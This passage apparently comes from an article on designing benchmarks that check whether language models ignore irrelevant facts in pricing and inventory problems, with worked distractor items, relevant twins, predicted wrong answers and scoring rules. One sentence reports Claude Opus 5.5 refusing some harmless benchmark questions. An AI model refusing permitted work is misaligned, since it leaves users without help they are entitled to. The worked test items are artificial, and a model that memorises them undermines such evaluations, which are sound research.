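Rent of 200 a week leaves the mug shop's best price at 30 because it reduces profit by 200 at every price. *OPT-Engine* (Chen, Cheng and colleagues, 2026), a framework that generates optimisation problems for testing language models, generalises this by replacing an objective f(x) with f(x) + K, where K is a random constant that does not depend on the decision. The best solution does not change. K can be positive or negative, so the proof covers grants and subsidies as well as rents. It also covers a past expense such as "The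 owner spent 5,000 on new shelves last year".

The proof compares only prices, but the shop may also be able to close. Money already spent on shelves is gone either way, so it can never make closing better. The same is true of rent that the shop must pay even when closed, because closing gives up 800 a week and saves nothing. If the rent ends when the shop closes, closing is the best choice once the rent exceeds 800 a week.

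In the matching version where the rent matters, the rent is 900 a week and the owner can end the lease at no cost. The shop would lose 100 a week even at its best price, so the right answer is to close, and a model that answers 30 has ignored a relevant fact. A rent of exactly 800 would make closing and staying open equally good. To keep the rent irrelevant, the tester can either rule out closing in the prompt or set the rent well below the best profit before rent.

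Whether a fee is small enough to ignore depends on the version of the problem. The newsvendor with a cost of 3 expects to earn 1,012.50, so a stall fee of 200 that the seller pays only on days of business does not change the best order. Schweitzer and Cachon also used a low-margin product with a cost of 9, for which the best order is 75 and the expected profit is 112.50. The same fee would exceed that profit, so the seller would do better to stay at home.

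A second twin is the delivery charge of 4 a mug, which grows with sales and moves the best price to 32. This twin is the better one for catching models that ignore all costs, because the model still has to give a price and the answers are easy to compare.

The predicted wrong answer is 32.50, from spreading the rent over the 40 mugs sold at a price of 30. A model may repeat the calculation to account for lower sales at the higher price. At 32.50 the shop sells 35 mugs, so the rent is 5.71 a mug and the price rises to 32.86. Further rounds settle at 32.93. The tester should count answers from 32.50 to 32.93 together because they come from the same mistake. In the newsvendor problem, the wrong answer depends more on the number of units the model divides by. Spreading an overhead of 200 over the 225 units ordered raises the apparent unit cost to 3.89 and gives an order of about 203. Spreading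 it over the average demand of 150 gives about 192.

Fixed costs have no effect on the best order only if the seller's goal is to maximize expected profit. Schweitzer and Cachon prove that a seller who dislikes losses more than equal gains orders less than 225. For such a seller an overhead also matters, because it makes a loss more likely. If each franc of loss counts double, the best order is about 212 without an overhead and about 208 with an overhead of 200. A model's decision to order less because of the overhead could therefore be justified unless the prompt sets the goal. Liu and colleagues' prompt set it by asking for the highest cumulative profit, though "highest expected profit" would be more exact for a single order.

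### Other products and places

One distractor is "The shop's branch in another town sells the same mug for 34." The owner's total profit is the sum of the two shops' profits. If this shop's price doesn't affect the branch, the branch's profit is another constant, so the best price is still 30. The predicted wrong answer is 34, which would reduce profit by 32 a week.

Facts about another business are irrelevant if the two businesses share nothing that the decision affects. Gallego and van Ryzin's *A Multiproduct Dynamic Pricing Problem and Its Applications to Network Yield Management* models a firm whose products draw on the same limited stock of components, and where demand for each product depends on the prices of all of them. Either link is enough to make another product relevant.

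Saucer sales can affect the best mug price through demand. "The shop also sells saucers and earns 4 on each" is a distractor if the prompt adds that mug prices don't affect saucer sales. In the twin, every customer who buys a mug also buys a saucer, so each mug brings in an extra 4, as if it cost 6 instead of 10, and the best price falls to 28. The pair is useful because 28 is also the most natural wrong answer to the distractor. A model that answers 28 to both has treated the two products as linked even though the distractor prompt ruled that out. This error reduces profit by only 8 a week.

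*Experimental Designs for Multi-Item Multi-Period Inventory Control* (2025) gives the mathematics for stock, treating several products that share one warehouse. It adds a charge λ for each unit of space, a standard device for problems with a shared limit. If the best separate orders all fit, λ is zero and the orders don't change. If they don't fit, λ rises until they do and acts as an additional cost per unit.

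Suppose the newsvendor also sells a second magazine with the same price, cost and demand. The two best orders total 450, which fits in a storeroom for 500, so 225 of each is still best and the second magazine is a distractor. The predicted wrong answer is 250 of each, from a model that divides the storeroom equally and fills it. If the storeroom holds only 400, each order falls to 200, which corresponds to a λ of 1, since the critical ratio drops from 9/12 to 8/12. A shared budget or shared staff would link the products in the same way, so "the two products have separate storage, budgets and customers" is a safer condition than "the products are unrelated".

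### Bulk discounts

A bulk discount can change the best order even when the original best order is too small to qualify for it. Schweitzer and Cachon's low-margin product has a cost of 9, a best order of 75 and an expected profit of 112.50. If the supplier offers 15 percent off the whole order for 100 units or more, a tester might wrongly classify the discount as a distractor because 75 is below 100, just as an order of 225 is below a storeroom limit of 250.

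The proof for capacity limits doesn't apply to discounts, because a limit makes some of the other orders impossible, while a discount makes some of them better. At 15 percent off, a unit costs 7.65 and the critical ratio rises from 0.25 to 4.35/12, or 0.3625. The best order is then 108.75, in practice 109, and the expected profit is about 236.50, more than double the profit without the discount. A model that still orders 75 gives up over half of that profit.

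Small changes in the terms make the discount irrelevant again:

| Supplier's offer | Best order of 100 or more | Its expected profit | Best order overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| No discount | 100 | 100.00 | 75 |
| 15% off the whole order from 100 units | 109 | 236.53 | 109 |
| 15% off only the units beyond 100 | 109 | 101.53 | 75 |
| 15% off the whole order from 200 units | 100 | 100.00 | 75 |

An order of 75 earns 112.50 under all four offers. In the third row, the seller pays the full 9 for each of the first 100 units, which lowers the profit from an order of 109 by 135, to below 112.50. In the last row, the smallest order that gets the discount is 200, which earns only 70. A discount on the whole order no longer changes the best order size once its threshold is above 187.5 units.

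The version with a threshold of 200 is therefore a proper distractor, and the version with a threshold of 100 is its twin. The predicted wrong answer is to order 200, which is enough to qualify but loses 42.50 of a possible 112.50, or 38 percent.

Jucker and Rosenblatt (1985), in *Single-period inventory models with demand uncertainty and quantity discounts*, solve the newsvendor problem with discounts on the whole order by comparing the cost and benefit of additional units. They argue that such discounts affect buyers' behaviour in more complex ways than earlier work had suggested. For example, with the threshold at 100, 100 discounted units cost 765 and 86 full-price units cost 774, so a buyer who wants 86 does better to order 100 and throw 14 away. The twin therefore has a visible trap of its own, because any order from 86 to 99 units costs more than an order of 100.

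A discount can also matter when the best order already qualifies for it. At a cost of 3, the best order is 225, well above the 100 needed to qualify, but 15 percent off lowers the cost to 2.55 and raises the best order to about 236. To make the discount irrelevant, the tester has to state in the prompt that 3 is the price after the discount. In the mug shop, a 15 percent supplier discount on weekly orders of 50 or more would lower the best price from 30 to 25, where the shop sells 50 mugs and earns 825 instead of 800.

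Other facts that improve an option, such as a new supplier, a subsidy for large orders or an extra delivery van, need the same kind of proof. The tester has to find the best of the improved decisions and show that it still earns less than the old best decision, not just that the old one is still possible and earns what it did before.

### The types side by side

The table starts from a best price of 30 in the mug shop and a best order of 225 for the newsvendor. The last row instead uses a unit cost of 9, which makes the best order 75.

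| Distractor | Why the best decision stays | Condition to put in the prompt | Relevant twin and its best decision | Predicted wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mug supply limited to 60 | Profit changes only at prices below 20, which are all worse | Demand is certain, and the shop pays only for mugs it sells | Limit of 30: price 35 | 20 |
| Storeroom for 250 units | Only worse orders drop out | The limit is for this product alone | Storeroom for 200: order 200 | 250 |
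| Rival charges 26 | The demand curve already holds at 26 | The rival keeps its price | 8 more mugs sold at every price: price 32 | 26 |
| Demand 20% higher in another season (newsvendor) | Nothing links the two periods | Leftovers are worthless, and customers don't wait | The rise applies now: order 270 | 270 |
| Mug demand 20% higher this week | Profit is 1.2 times as high at every price | The rise is proportional, and supply is ample | 20 more mugs sold at every price: price 35 | 35 or 36 |
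| Rent of 200 a week | Profit falls by 200 at every price | The goal is expected profit, and closing is not an option | Avoidable rent of 900: close. Delivery charge of 4 a mug: price 32 | 32.50 to 32.93 |
| Branch elsewhere charges 34 | The branch's profit is a constant | No shared customers, stock or budget | A saucer earning 4 sold with every mug: price 28 | 34 |
| 15% off whole orders of 200 or more | The best discounted order earns 70, against 112.50 | The discount has one threshold, and 9 is the price before it | Threshold of 100: order 109 | 200 |

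## Writing the problems and checking that the added facts are irrelevant

A proof shows that an added fact leaves the best decision unchanged in a formula, but the model reads a written problem, and its wording can imply things that aren't in the formula. To write a test problem, the tester draws numbers, solves the problem without the added fact, writes it out from a template, then inserts the fact and solves it again to check that the answer is the same. People who haven't seen the formula then read the problem and look for any way the added fact could matter.

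### From numbers to text

In the pricing problem it is easiest to choose the answer first. If a mug costs c and the shop sells a − bp mugs at a price of p, the best price is halfway between c and a/b, the price at which sales stop. To get a best price of P, the tester picks P, c and b and sets

a = b(2P − c)

Setting P = 30, c = 10 and b = 2 gives a = 100, as in the original mug shop. Setting P = 46, c = 18 and b = 3 gives a = 222, so a second shop sells 222 − 3p mugs at price p. At its best price of 46, it sells 84 mugs and makes a profit of 2,352.

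The tester can choose the wrong answer that misusing the rent should produce, then calculate the rent from it. A model that spreads the rent over the mugs sold raises its price by the rent divided by twice the number of mugs sold. For the second shop, which sells 84 mugs, a rent of 2 × 84 × 3 = 504 would raise the price by 3, from 46 to 49. A rent of 17 would raise it by only 0.10, so a model that misused the rent would still get the right answer after rounding.

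Some numbers satisfy the proof but make a useless problem. A supply limit of 40 mugs doesn't change the first shop's best price of 30, but the shop sells exactly 40 mugs at that price, so a model that treats the limit as a target gets the right answer by mistake. With a limit of 50, the same model answers 25, but so does a model that forgets what the mugs cost, so the answer doesn't show which mistake was made. *Are Reasoning Vision-Language Models Robust to Semantic Visual Distractions?*, a 2026 benchmark that adds misleading notes to images, has a rule against the first flaw. The model that writes the notes must never use the correct answer as a distractor's value. It must also list the facts needed for the answer and leave them unchanged. In the mug problem, those are the unit cost, the demand formula and the goal.

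A template then turns the numbers into text. In *GSM-Symbolic*, Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues (2025) made templates from 100 problems in GSM8K, the collection of school mathematics problems that Shi and colleagues also used, and generated 50 versions of each. A template gives a range for every number and the conditions the numbers must meet together, such as the toys in four containers adding up to the stated total. Automated checks confirmed that no original number was left in the template and that the original numbers still gave the original answer. The researchers read ten samples from each template and, after running the models, rechecked every question that fewer than two models had solved.

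A template for the mug shop needs one slot for the added sentence:

> A shop sells mugs that cost it 10 each. At a price of p it sells 100 − 2p mugs a week. [Added sentence.] What price gives the highest weekly profit?

| Version | Added sentence | Best price |
|---|---|---|
| Clean version | None | 30 |
| Distractor | The shop pays 200 a week in rent. | 30 |
| Relevant twin | The shop pays 4 for the delivery of each mug. | 32 |
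| Neutral filler | The shop has a green door and a wooden bench. | 30 |

Neutral filler is added text about as long as the irrelevant fact, but with no number and no bearing on the problem. If mentioning a green door changes the model's answer as much as mentioning an irrelevant rent figure does, the rent figure itself did not cause the change.

The program that fills the template's slots should also pass the numbers to the solver, so that the text and the solution use the same values. The template's wording can still describe a different problem from the one the code solves. For example, "15 percent off orders of 100 or more" can mean a discount on the whole order or only on the units beyond 100, and the best order can depend on which is meant. To catch such mismatches, someone who hasn't seen the code should solve a sample of the problems from the text alone.

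### Fresh numbers and remembered problems

Schweitzer and Cachon published their newsvendor problem and its answer, 225, in 2000. A model that remembers the answer can give it without solving the problem, and may well do so whatever irrelevant facts are added. Memorisation would then look like an ability to ignore those facts. *GSM-SEM* (2026), a set of reworded GSM8K problems, was motivated by the same concern, that high scores on well-known benchmarks may partly reflect memorisation. Mirzadeh and colleagues found that 21 of their 25 models scored higher on the original 100 problems than they typically did on the redrawn versions.

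Replacing the numbers in a problem may make the calculation harder. Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez (2026), in *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest*, retested 20 of the same models and found a statistically significant change in accuracy for only 8. The redrawn problems had systematically larger numbers than the originals, and after adjusting for this, only 4 of the 8 changes remained significant. The paper did not examine the problems with irrelevant statements.

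One measure of numerical load adds up the base-10 logarithms of the whole numbers in a problem, which roughly counts their digits. The clean mug problem contains 10, 100 and 2, for a load of 3.3. Adding a rent of 200 raises the load to 5.6, even if the reader ignores the rent. Neutral filler can't control for this because it contains no numbers, but a relevant twin can if its number is about as long. Supply limits of 60 and 30 are a better matched pair than a rent of 200 and a delivery charge of 4. Every version of a problem should also use the same draw of numbers, so that awkward numbers affect all versions alike.

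Another way to avoid remembered answers is to write new problems. *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic* describes GSM1k, a set of 1,205 problems that people wrote in the style of GSM8K. Annotators who saw one new problem among four old ones picked it out 21.83 percent of the time, against 20 percent by chance. The same check would work for distractors. If readers can pick out the added sentence much more often than chance, a model may also recognise it by its style, without working out whether it matters.

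### Position and length

*Understanding the Effects of Distractors on Reasoning Vision-Language Models* (2025) tells the model that writes the distractors to put them between the given facts and the final question, and only to insert sentences. With a fixed slot, the distractor, its twin and the filler all interrupt the problem at the same point. If the rent came at the end and the delivery charge at the beginning, a difference in their effects could come from their positions. To check whether position matters, a tester can run every version with the slot in two places.

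The amount of added text also needs care. *MINTEval* (2026), a test of memory in AI agents, inserted one, three or five sentences between the facts in a story, and performance generally fell as the number grew. In *Lost in the Noise* (2026), the kind of text also mattered, but mostly on tasks other than mathematics. Across a mixed set of tasks, Gemini 2.5 Pro averaged 77.8 percent with no added text, 70.8 percent with random documents in the prompt, 62.5 percent with unrelated chat, and 48.0 percent with misleading text closely related to the question. On competition mathematics, each kind of text lowered the score by 4 to 7 points, and the closely related text was no worse than the rest. Filler is therefore necessary even in a numerical test, since any extra text may reduce accuracy.

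### GSM-NoOp and its rerun

The best-known result on irrelevant facts comes from GSM-NoOp, a second dataset that Mirzadeh and colleagues introduced with GSM-Symbolic in October 2024. In programming, a "no-op" is an instruction that does nothing. The researchers added statements to their templates that seemed relevant but did not affect the answer. In one problem, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, "but five of them were a bit smaller than average". The correct total is 190, but OpenAI's o1-mini and Meta's Llama 3 8B both subtracted the five small kiwis and answered 185.

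Accuracy fell for every model:

| Model | New names and numbers | With an irrelevant statement as well |
|---|---|---|
| Phi-3-mini | 80.7% | 18.0% |
| Llama 3 8B | 74.6% | 18.6% |
| GPT-4o | 94.9% | 63.1% |
| o1-preview | 92.7% | 77.4% |

The often-quoted drop of 65 points is for Phi-3-mini, measured from its score of 83.7 percent on the original GSM8K. Mirzadeh and colleagues concluded that the models matched patterns from their training data and could not tell which information was needed to solve a problem.

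A rerun in March 2026 reached a different conclusion. Mirzadeh and colleagues had not released the GSM-NoOp problems, so Claude Opus 4.6 wrote new irrelevant statements for 1,000 GSM-Symbolic questions, using the three published examples as a guide. Removing malformed statements left 945, and the drop in accuracy on these was close to the original one. Claude Opus and GPT-5.5 then labelled each statement as truly irrelevant, ambiguous or actually relevant. GPT-5.5 labelled only 117 (12.4 percent) as truly irrelevant, although Claude Opus 4.6 had been instructed to avoid ambiguity when writing them. On those 117, GPT-4o, Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Haiku 4.5 lost between 0 and 2 points, which is statistically indistinguishable from no loss.

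These were some of the statements:

| GPT-5.5's verdict | Statement |
|---|---|
| Kept | The store gives 15 percent off purchases of 50 or more anchors |
| Kept | Luis took 3 unpaid days off in February (the question is about a later total) |
| Kept | 4 of the boys are siblings of some of the girls |
| Rejected | Although 3 of Qasim's baskets were later confirmed as 2-pointers, not 3-pointers |
| Rejected | Though last month they were on sale for €12 each |
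| Rejected | Though last season the same bags used to contain 8 kg each |

The anchor discount is irrelevant only because the question fixes how many anchors the customer buys. If the question were an ordering decision, the buyer could raise the order to 50 to get the discount, so the statement would need the separate proof that bulk discounts require. *GSM-Plus-BN* (2026), a set of altered school problems in Bangla, has an even clearer example, which asks how many bolts of fibre a shirt needs and adds that each bolt normally costs 5 dollars but is 5 dollars cheaper today. The count doesn't depend on the price, but a buyer choosing how much fibre to order would want to know that the fibre was free.

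The two auditors agreed poorly. Claude Opus kept 36 percent of the statements and GPT-5.5 kept 12 percent. Cohen's kappa, which is 0 when agreement is at chance and 1 when two judges always agree, was 0.32. If that figure refers to the choice between keeping and rejecting, the models agreed on about 73 percent of statements, where chance would give 61 percent. Much of the disagreement is then about strictness, because at these rates kappa can't exceed about 0.40 even if Claude Opus keeps everything that GPT-5.5 does. The drops were indistinguishable from zero under either auditor, so the main result doesn't depend on which was right.

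### Failed reasoning or a reasonable inference

The rerun's explanation is that the models made a sensible guess. People mention things for a reason, and nearly every number in a school mathematics problem belongs in the calculation. Someone who mentions that five kiwis were small may not want them counted.

That defence works for some of the original problems and not for others. In the kiwi problem, the smaller kiwis still count toward the total. Another problem lists what school supplies "now cost" and asks what Liam should pay now, given that prices were 10 percent lower last year. The answer is 291 dollars, but o1-preview took 10 percent off and answered 261.90. A third problem asks how much more 10 loaves cost than 10 muffins "if we plan to donate" some of them. The donation is part of this question, and a reader could reasonably think that it asks about the food left over.

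An experiment by Mirzadeh and colleagues separates the explanations better than the examples do. Their prompts usually begin with eight solved problems, which they replaced with problems from GSM-NoOp whose solutions ignored the added statement. If a model had used such statements only because it misunderstood what the questioner wanted, the eight solved problems should have corrected it. Llama 3 8B's accuracy went from 18.6 to 19.2 percent, and Phi-3-medium's fell from 29.4 to 22.6 percent. Such a misunderstanding is therefore not enough to explain the errors of these two models, which are small and by now old.

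For GPT-4o, the rerun is better evidence because it tested the same version of the model as the original study. GPT-4o lost about 32 points on the original problems but almost none on statements that a strict auditor judged irrelevant. So it could ignore an irrelevant fact when nothing suggested that the fact should count, which makes the claim that models of that generation couldn't distinguish relevant from irrelevant information too broad.

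But an audit can also remove the hard problems. GPT-5.5 rejected the statement about last season's bags, though "used to" makes it clear that the old weight no longer applies. Like the rejected sale price, this statement gives a second value for a number the problem needs, which a weak solver might use by mistake. The accepted statement about siblings gives nothing to calculate with. An auditor who rejects every fact that "a reasonable solver" might use will also reject many that only a weak solver would use, so the remaining problems may be fair but easy. With 117 problems left, each counts for 0.85 of a percentage point, so the rerun could also have missed a small real effect.

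The statement about Qasim's baskets, by contrast, doesn't belong in the test, because it probably changes his points total. A tester should therefore record why each problem failed the audit. Problems whose answer changes must be removed, but those that only offer a tempting second value can stay as a separate group, with their results reported next to those of the accepted problems. The tester should also finish the audit before any model takes the test, so that nobody can reject a problem because a favoured model got it wrong.

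Rewording can make some problems usable. All three rejected statements in the table begin with "although" or "though", and none of the accepted ones do. The kiwi problem uses "but". These words signal that what follows qualifies what came before. Yang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Iterative LLM-Based Generation and Refinement of Distracting Conditions in Math Word Problems*, tell their models to avoid these conjunctions. "Five of Sunday's kiwis were a bit smaller than average" states the same fact without hinting that it should change the count, so if a model still subtracts five, the error is harder to blame on the wording.

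### Settling the reading without giving the answer

For each distractor, the tester can solve the problem under every way a reader might understand the sentence and check that the answer stays the same. The mug shop's rent might continue or end if the shop closed, but at 200 a week the best price is 30 either way, so choosing that figure avoids having to say which is true.

No choice of number makes the rival's price of 26 irrelevant, so the tester has to add a condition such as "this demand curve already reflects competitors' prices". This removes the ambiguity, but it is also nearly an instruction to ignore the rival. A general instruction to ignore irrelevant information helped in Shi and colleagues' test, and a sentence pointing to the specific fact could easily help more. Yang, Li and colleagues forbid such hints in their distractors, for example "but it isn't counted in". That rule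 does no harm in school arithmetic, but a pricing problem without the condition has no single right answer.

One remedy is to put the condition in the clean version too, so that only the rival's price differs between the two versions. This makes the comparison fair, but the measured effect will probably be smaller than in an ordinary business email, where people seldom explain the demand curve. The relevant twin can't use the same sentence, because there the rival has changed its price since the shop worked out the formula.

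A better remedy gives the reader the facts needed to see that the rival's price is irrelevant, and leaves the conclusion to the reader:

> The shop estimated this formula while its rival charged 26. Whenever the rival raises its price by 1, the shop sells 2 more mugs a week, whatever price the shop charges. The rival now charges 26 and will not change its price.

The rival's price hasn't moved, so demand is still 100 − 2p and the best price is still 30. Changing "now charges 26" to "now charges 30" gives the twin, in which customers buy 8 more mugs at every price and the best price is 32. The two texts differ in a single number, and neither includes a sentence about what to ignore. The predicted wrong answer is now 43, which a model would reach by multiplying the rival's whole price by 2 and adding 52 mugs to demand. The passage is longer than the one-line version and requires more reasoning,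 so its filler must also be longer.

The tester can also run the short version without any condition. Changing the price isn't a mistake in that version, so the result can't count towards an error rate. But it does show how often the model treats a rival's price as a reason to change its own when the text doesn't say whether the rival's price matters, which a shop owner might want to know.

Mentioning a fact, such as a rival's price, suggests that it matters, but this suggestion disappears if the model has to ask for the fact. In the test by Tang and colleagues, an agent that plans with incomplete records can question a simulated person, who answers only questions about a specific object. That setup measures something slightly different, though, because the model also has to decide what to ask.

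### Distractors written by models

Language models can write thousands of distractors with little effort, but rules that keep the distractors irrelevant tend to make them obvious. *Cutting Through the Noise* (2024) gave a model three such rules: an added quantity must not be related to the existing ones or derived from them, it must not share a physical unit with them, and the added text must not give new numbers about them. In one resulting problem, the question is about puppies and the distractor is a shelter whose volume grows from 500 to 700 cubic feet. Accuracy fell by about 2 to 6 points on GSM8K problems altered in this way. In the mug shop example, the ban on shared units alone would exclude the rent and the rival's price, which are in money, and the supply limit, which is in mugs, leaving distractors like the size of the shop floor.

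Yang, Li and colleagues criticise distractors of this kind, such as the humidity in a pet shop, because readers soon learn that they never matter. Their method replaces fixed rules with a loop of five steps:

1. A model adds one irrelevant condition to a problem, with the original solution in view.
2. A second prompt checks that the condition brings in a new number or a new numerical relationship.
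3. Another checks that the altered problem is harder than the original.
4. The next looks for desirable features, such as a direct link to the people and things in the story.
5. The last looks for faults, including new background stories, unclear pronouns and open hints that the condition is unnecessary.

A condition that fails goes back to the writer with a short explanation. In one problem that passed, a man eats two large and two small pizzas, and the added fact is the number of slices in a medium pizza. This is a much better distractor than humidity because it is the same kind of quantity as the numbers needed for the answer.

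The checks are less reliable. GPT-3.5-turbo both wrote and judged the conditions. In one rejected problem, a girl sells lottery tickets and passes a 10 percent fee on to charity, but the explanation for the rejection refers to a three-digit serial number that appears nowhere in the problem. In another, the added condition gave Betty 2 dollars more from her grandparents, which cut the amount she still needed from 5 dollars to 3, and the model correctly rejected it. Yang, Li and colleagues nevertheless consider a separate check of the solution unnecessary, because they instruct the model to keep the original solution when it writes the conditions.

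They also treat a large drop in accuracy as evidence that their problems are good. Llama 2 7B scored 62.00 percent on GSM8K and 40.24 percent on their problems, a drop of 21.76 points, compared with about 6 points on two earlier altered sets. But accuracy also drops when a problem's answer has changed without anyone noticing, because the model's correct answer no longer matches the answer key. The third step adds to this risk by favouring problems that seem harder, whether because of a tempting number or an unclear sentence.

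A solver can check whether an added fact changes the best decision, which is the riskiest judgement to leave to people or models. The writing model produces each added sentence together with the change it makes to the objective or the limits. The solver then recomputes the best decision, and any sentence that changes it is sent back. People or other models only have to judge whether the sentence matches the formal change and reads naturally.

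*DAGGER* keeps the original text of each problem unchanged by having a model produce only new sentences and the positions where they go. The model writes three kinds of sentence: numbers about a related person or thing, a different property of the same thing (such as its weight when the question is about its price), and events with no net effect, such as a purchase that someone planned and then cancelled. GPT-4.1 checked that the answer had not changed, and then a native speaker of Bangla with mathematical training reviewed each problem.

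Of the 3,750 possible variants, three for each of 1,250 problems, 3,685 (98 percent) passed, compared with 12 percent in the GSM-NoOp rerun. Better writing may explain some of the difference, but the audits also used different criteria. The *DAGGER* audit checked whether the correct answer stayed the same, while the rerun checked whether a reasonable solver might use the fact. The small models' large losses on the *DAGGER* problems still show that distractors hurt such models, but some of the losses may come from defensible readings of the problems.

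Sutradhar, Krishnaswamy and colleagues (2026), in *WINSYN*, vary the check with the type of distractor. Their system simulates months of office email and asks questions about it. It fixes the correct answers before it writes any emails and adds the distractors last, so a distractor can't influence the answer key. There are three types:

- **Process noise** is routine mail such as out-of-office replies, maintenance notices and invitations. The system approves it automatically, because it makes no claims about the project.
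- **Correction chains** contain a wrong statement that a later message puts right. A model compares the answer with and without the thread.
- **Messages from other projects** use similar names, such as "Dashboard 2.0" next to "Reporting Dashboard". They go through the same comparison.

Correction chains carry over well to decision problems. One email gives the cost of a mug as 12, and the next corrects it to 10. The best price is 30, but a model that uses the outdated cost answers 31, so the tester knows which wrong answer to look for. The order of the messages matters because the first email is irrelevant only once the second corrects it. The tester should not put an undated old figure after the new one, since a reader would then have good reason to believe the old figure.

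Automatic approval of added messages does not carry over to planning problems, where ordinary office messages can limit what the planner can do. An out-of-office reply is irrelevant to the question of who led a project last month, but if it comes from one of two drivers, it can change the best delivery schedule. A maintenance notice can close a storeroom, and a party can take staff away on a Friday. The solver has to check these limits like any others, and it has to check the finished mailbox as a whole, since some messages matter only in combination.

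## Running the comparison and measuring the effect

The problems that survive the audit for ambiguity go to the model in four versions: clean, with neutral filler, with the distractor and with the relevant twin. Each version needs its own conversation, because a model that has just answered 30 to the clean problem may simply repeat 30 when the rent appears. In the mug shop, with a rent of 200 a week as the distractor and a delivery charge of 4 a mug as the twin, four kinds of model would answer like this:

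| How the model behaves | Clean | Filler | Distractor | Twin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uses only the facts that matter | 30 | 30 | 30 | 32 |
| Ignores every added fact | 30 | 30 | 30 | 30 |
| Works every added number into the cost | 30 | 30 | 32.50 | 32 |
| Drifts upward whenever the text gets longer | 30 | 31 | 31 | 33 |

Comparing the distractor with the clean version gives the total change a shopkeeper would see after pasting the rent into the question. Comparing the distractor with the filler isolates the effect of the fact itself, which is zero for the model in the last row.

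Two studies of irrelevant text show how to match prompts in length and in the position of the target problem. *Cognitive Load Limits in Large Language Models* uses a "Long Control" prompt, padded with unrelated sentences from old literature until it is as long as the prompts with distractors. *Extraneous Cognitive Load in Large Language Models* (2026) keeps the target problem at the same relative position in all the versions it compares. It also builds its larger sets of distractors by adding to the smaller ones, so a difference between five and ten distractors can't come from replacing an easy set with a harder one.

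### What a test without twins rewards

A model that ignores too many facts can still score well on a test made only of distractors. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *The Model Says Walk*, found the reverse problem in tests of hidden constraints. A typical question asks whether to walk or drive to a car wash 50 metres away. The right answer is to drive, since the car has to be there, but a model that always recommends driving also gets it right. Li and colleagues therefore paired each question with a version that lacks the constraint, such as a trip to the car wash to buy a gift card.

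Ten models answered 100 pairs of questions, one version with the constraint and one without, seven times per version. Claude Opus 4.6 ranked first when only the questions with the constraint counted, at nearly 100 percent. But it also applied the constraint in 18 percent of its answers when there was none, and it ranked fourth on the paired score. A prompt that had raised GPT-5.4's accuracy by 9 points on a test with only one kind of question did not help it tell the paired versions apart.

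Their main measure, selectivity, is the share of answers that respect the constraint when it applies minus the share that respect it when it doesn't. It works because their questions have only two possible answers. With an open price, it can miss errors. In the problem where a rival charges 26, the best price is 30 with the distractor and 32 with the twin. A model that answered 43 to the distractor and 32 to the twin would have perfect selectivity, since it gave 32 only when 32 was right. For numerical decisions, the average of two accuracies is safer:

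balanced accuracy = (accuracy with the distractor + accuracy with the twin) / 2

A model that ignores every added fact scores 100 percent on the distractors and 0 percent on the twins, so its balanced accuracy is 50 percent. The tester should also report the two accuracies separately, because a model that uses every number can score 50 percent too, and it needs the opposite fix.

### Settings to fix before the run

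Language models can give different answers to the same prompt, so one run per version is weak evidence for any claim about a single problem. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, separates prediction noise, which comes from the model's varying answers to a fixed question, from data noise, which comes from the choice of questions. Averaging repeated runs reduces prediction noise, but only adding more questions reduces data noise.

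Wang illustrates the gains with HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems on which two models score about 50 percent. If the tester ignores that both models answered the same problems, the difference between their scores must be 11 points to be statistically significant. Comparing the models problem by problem lowers this to 8 points, and also averaging over repeated runs lowers it to between 2 and 4. A distractor test always allows the problem-by-problem comparison, because the same problem appears in every version.

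The number of runs needed depends on how much the model's answers vary. The temperature setting controls how random the answers are, and at zero they are almost fixed. Chen, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *Noise Floor Audit for Agent Benchmarks*, ran 150 tasks ten times each at temperature zero on three models, and only 0.7 to 2.7 percent of the tasks changed between right and wrong. More runs would add little at that setting. If users get answers at a higher temperature, though, the tester should use that temperature and repeat each version. A small pilot, with perhaps 50 clean problems run five times each, shows how much repetition the full test needs.

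The four versions of a problem should also run close together in time. *Most of the LLM Routing Gap Is Task Type* (2026) points out that a temporary service fault during one of two runs looks exactly like a model that changes its answers more often. If all the clean versions ran on Monday and all the versions with distractors on Tuesday, a fault on Tuesday would look like an effect of the distractors.

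Reasoning effort, the setting for how long a model thinks before it answers, can change the result more than the choice of model. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) measured how often models get every one of 16 tries right across four similar, easy questions. On arithmetic and rule-following tasks, Gemini 4 Carbon did so on 97.5 percent of question groups at high effort and 55.1 percent at low effort. Gemini 4 Neon scored about the same at its lowest and highest settings over the whole benchmark. A tester who doesn't know which setting users will choose should test at least a low one and a high one.

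Kelly and colleagues gave the models no tools, so that the results would reflect the models alone. A decision test can reasonably allow tools or not, because people let models run code for pricing and planning. Running code prevents arithmetic slips but doesn't protect a model from the distractor. If the model writes the profit as (p − 15)(100 − 2p) because it has spread the rent over 40 mugs, the program will return the wrong price, 32.50. Running the test with and without tools therefore helps separate arithmetic slips from errors in setting up the problem.

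The simplest answer format lets the model reason freely and finish with one line such as "Price: 30", which a program can read. Multiple-choice options would show the model the correct price. If another model does the grading, reading about the rent could lead it to mark correct answers as wrong. When Li and colleagues gave a grading model a description of the constraint, it marked nearly every correct answer to the versions without the constraint as wrong.

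The tester has to decide beforehand how to handle replies that contain no usable answer. Li and colleagues excluded them, at most 0.7 percent of the replies. Kelly and colleagues counted them as failures, which lowered Claude Opus 5.5's strictest score from 67.4 to 63.0 percent, mostly because it refused some harmless questions. Counting them as failures is better in a distractor test, because an added fact may lead a model to reason until it reaches its output limit, and excluding that reply would hide the effect.

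### Scoring the decision

The rent changes the highest profit but not the best price, so the prompt should ask only for the price. To measure how much profit a wrong price loses, the tester puts that price into the profit formula and ignores any profit figure in the reply.

The rounding tolerance should also apply to the price or the order, not to the profit it earns. Accepting any answer within 2 percent of the best profit would allow every price from 27.17 to 32.83 in the mug shop, including 32.50, the predicted wrong answer for the rent. In the newsvendor problem, it would allow orders from 194 to 256, including the 250 that a model gives if it fills the storeroom. A tolerance of 0.05 on the price, or one unit on the order, allows for rounding without hiding these mistakes. It must not allow an impossible decision. If the storeroom holds 200 units, an order of 201 is wrong even when the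 best order is 200.

### Four measures

Each problem in its clean version, together with the same problem containing the distractor, forms a pair. If the model answers the clean version correctly and the other version wrongly, the pair is a break. The reverse is a repair. The first measure, the accuracy drop, is the difference between the two:

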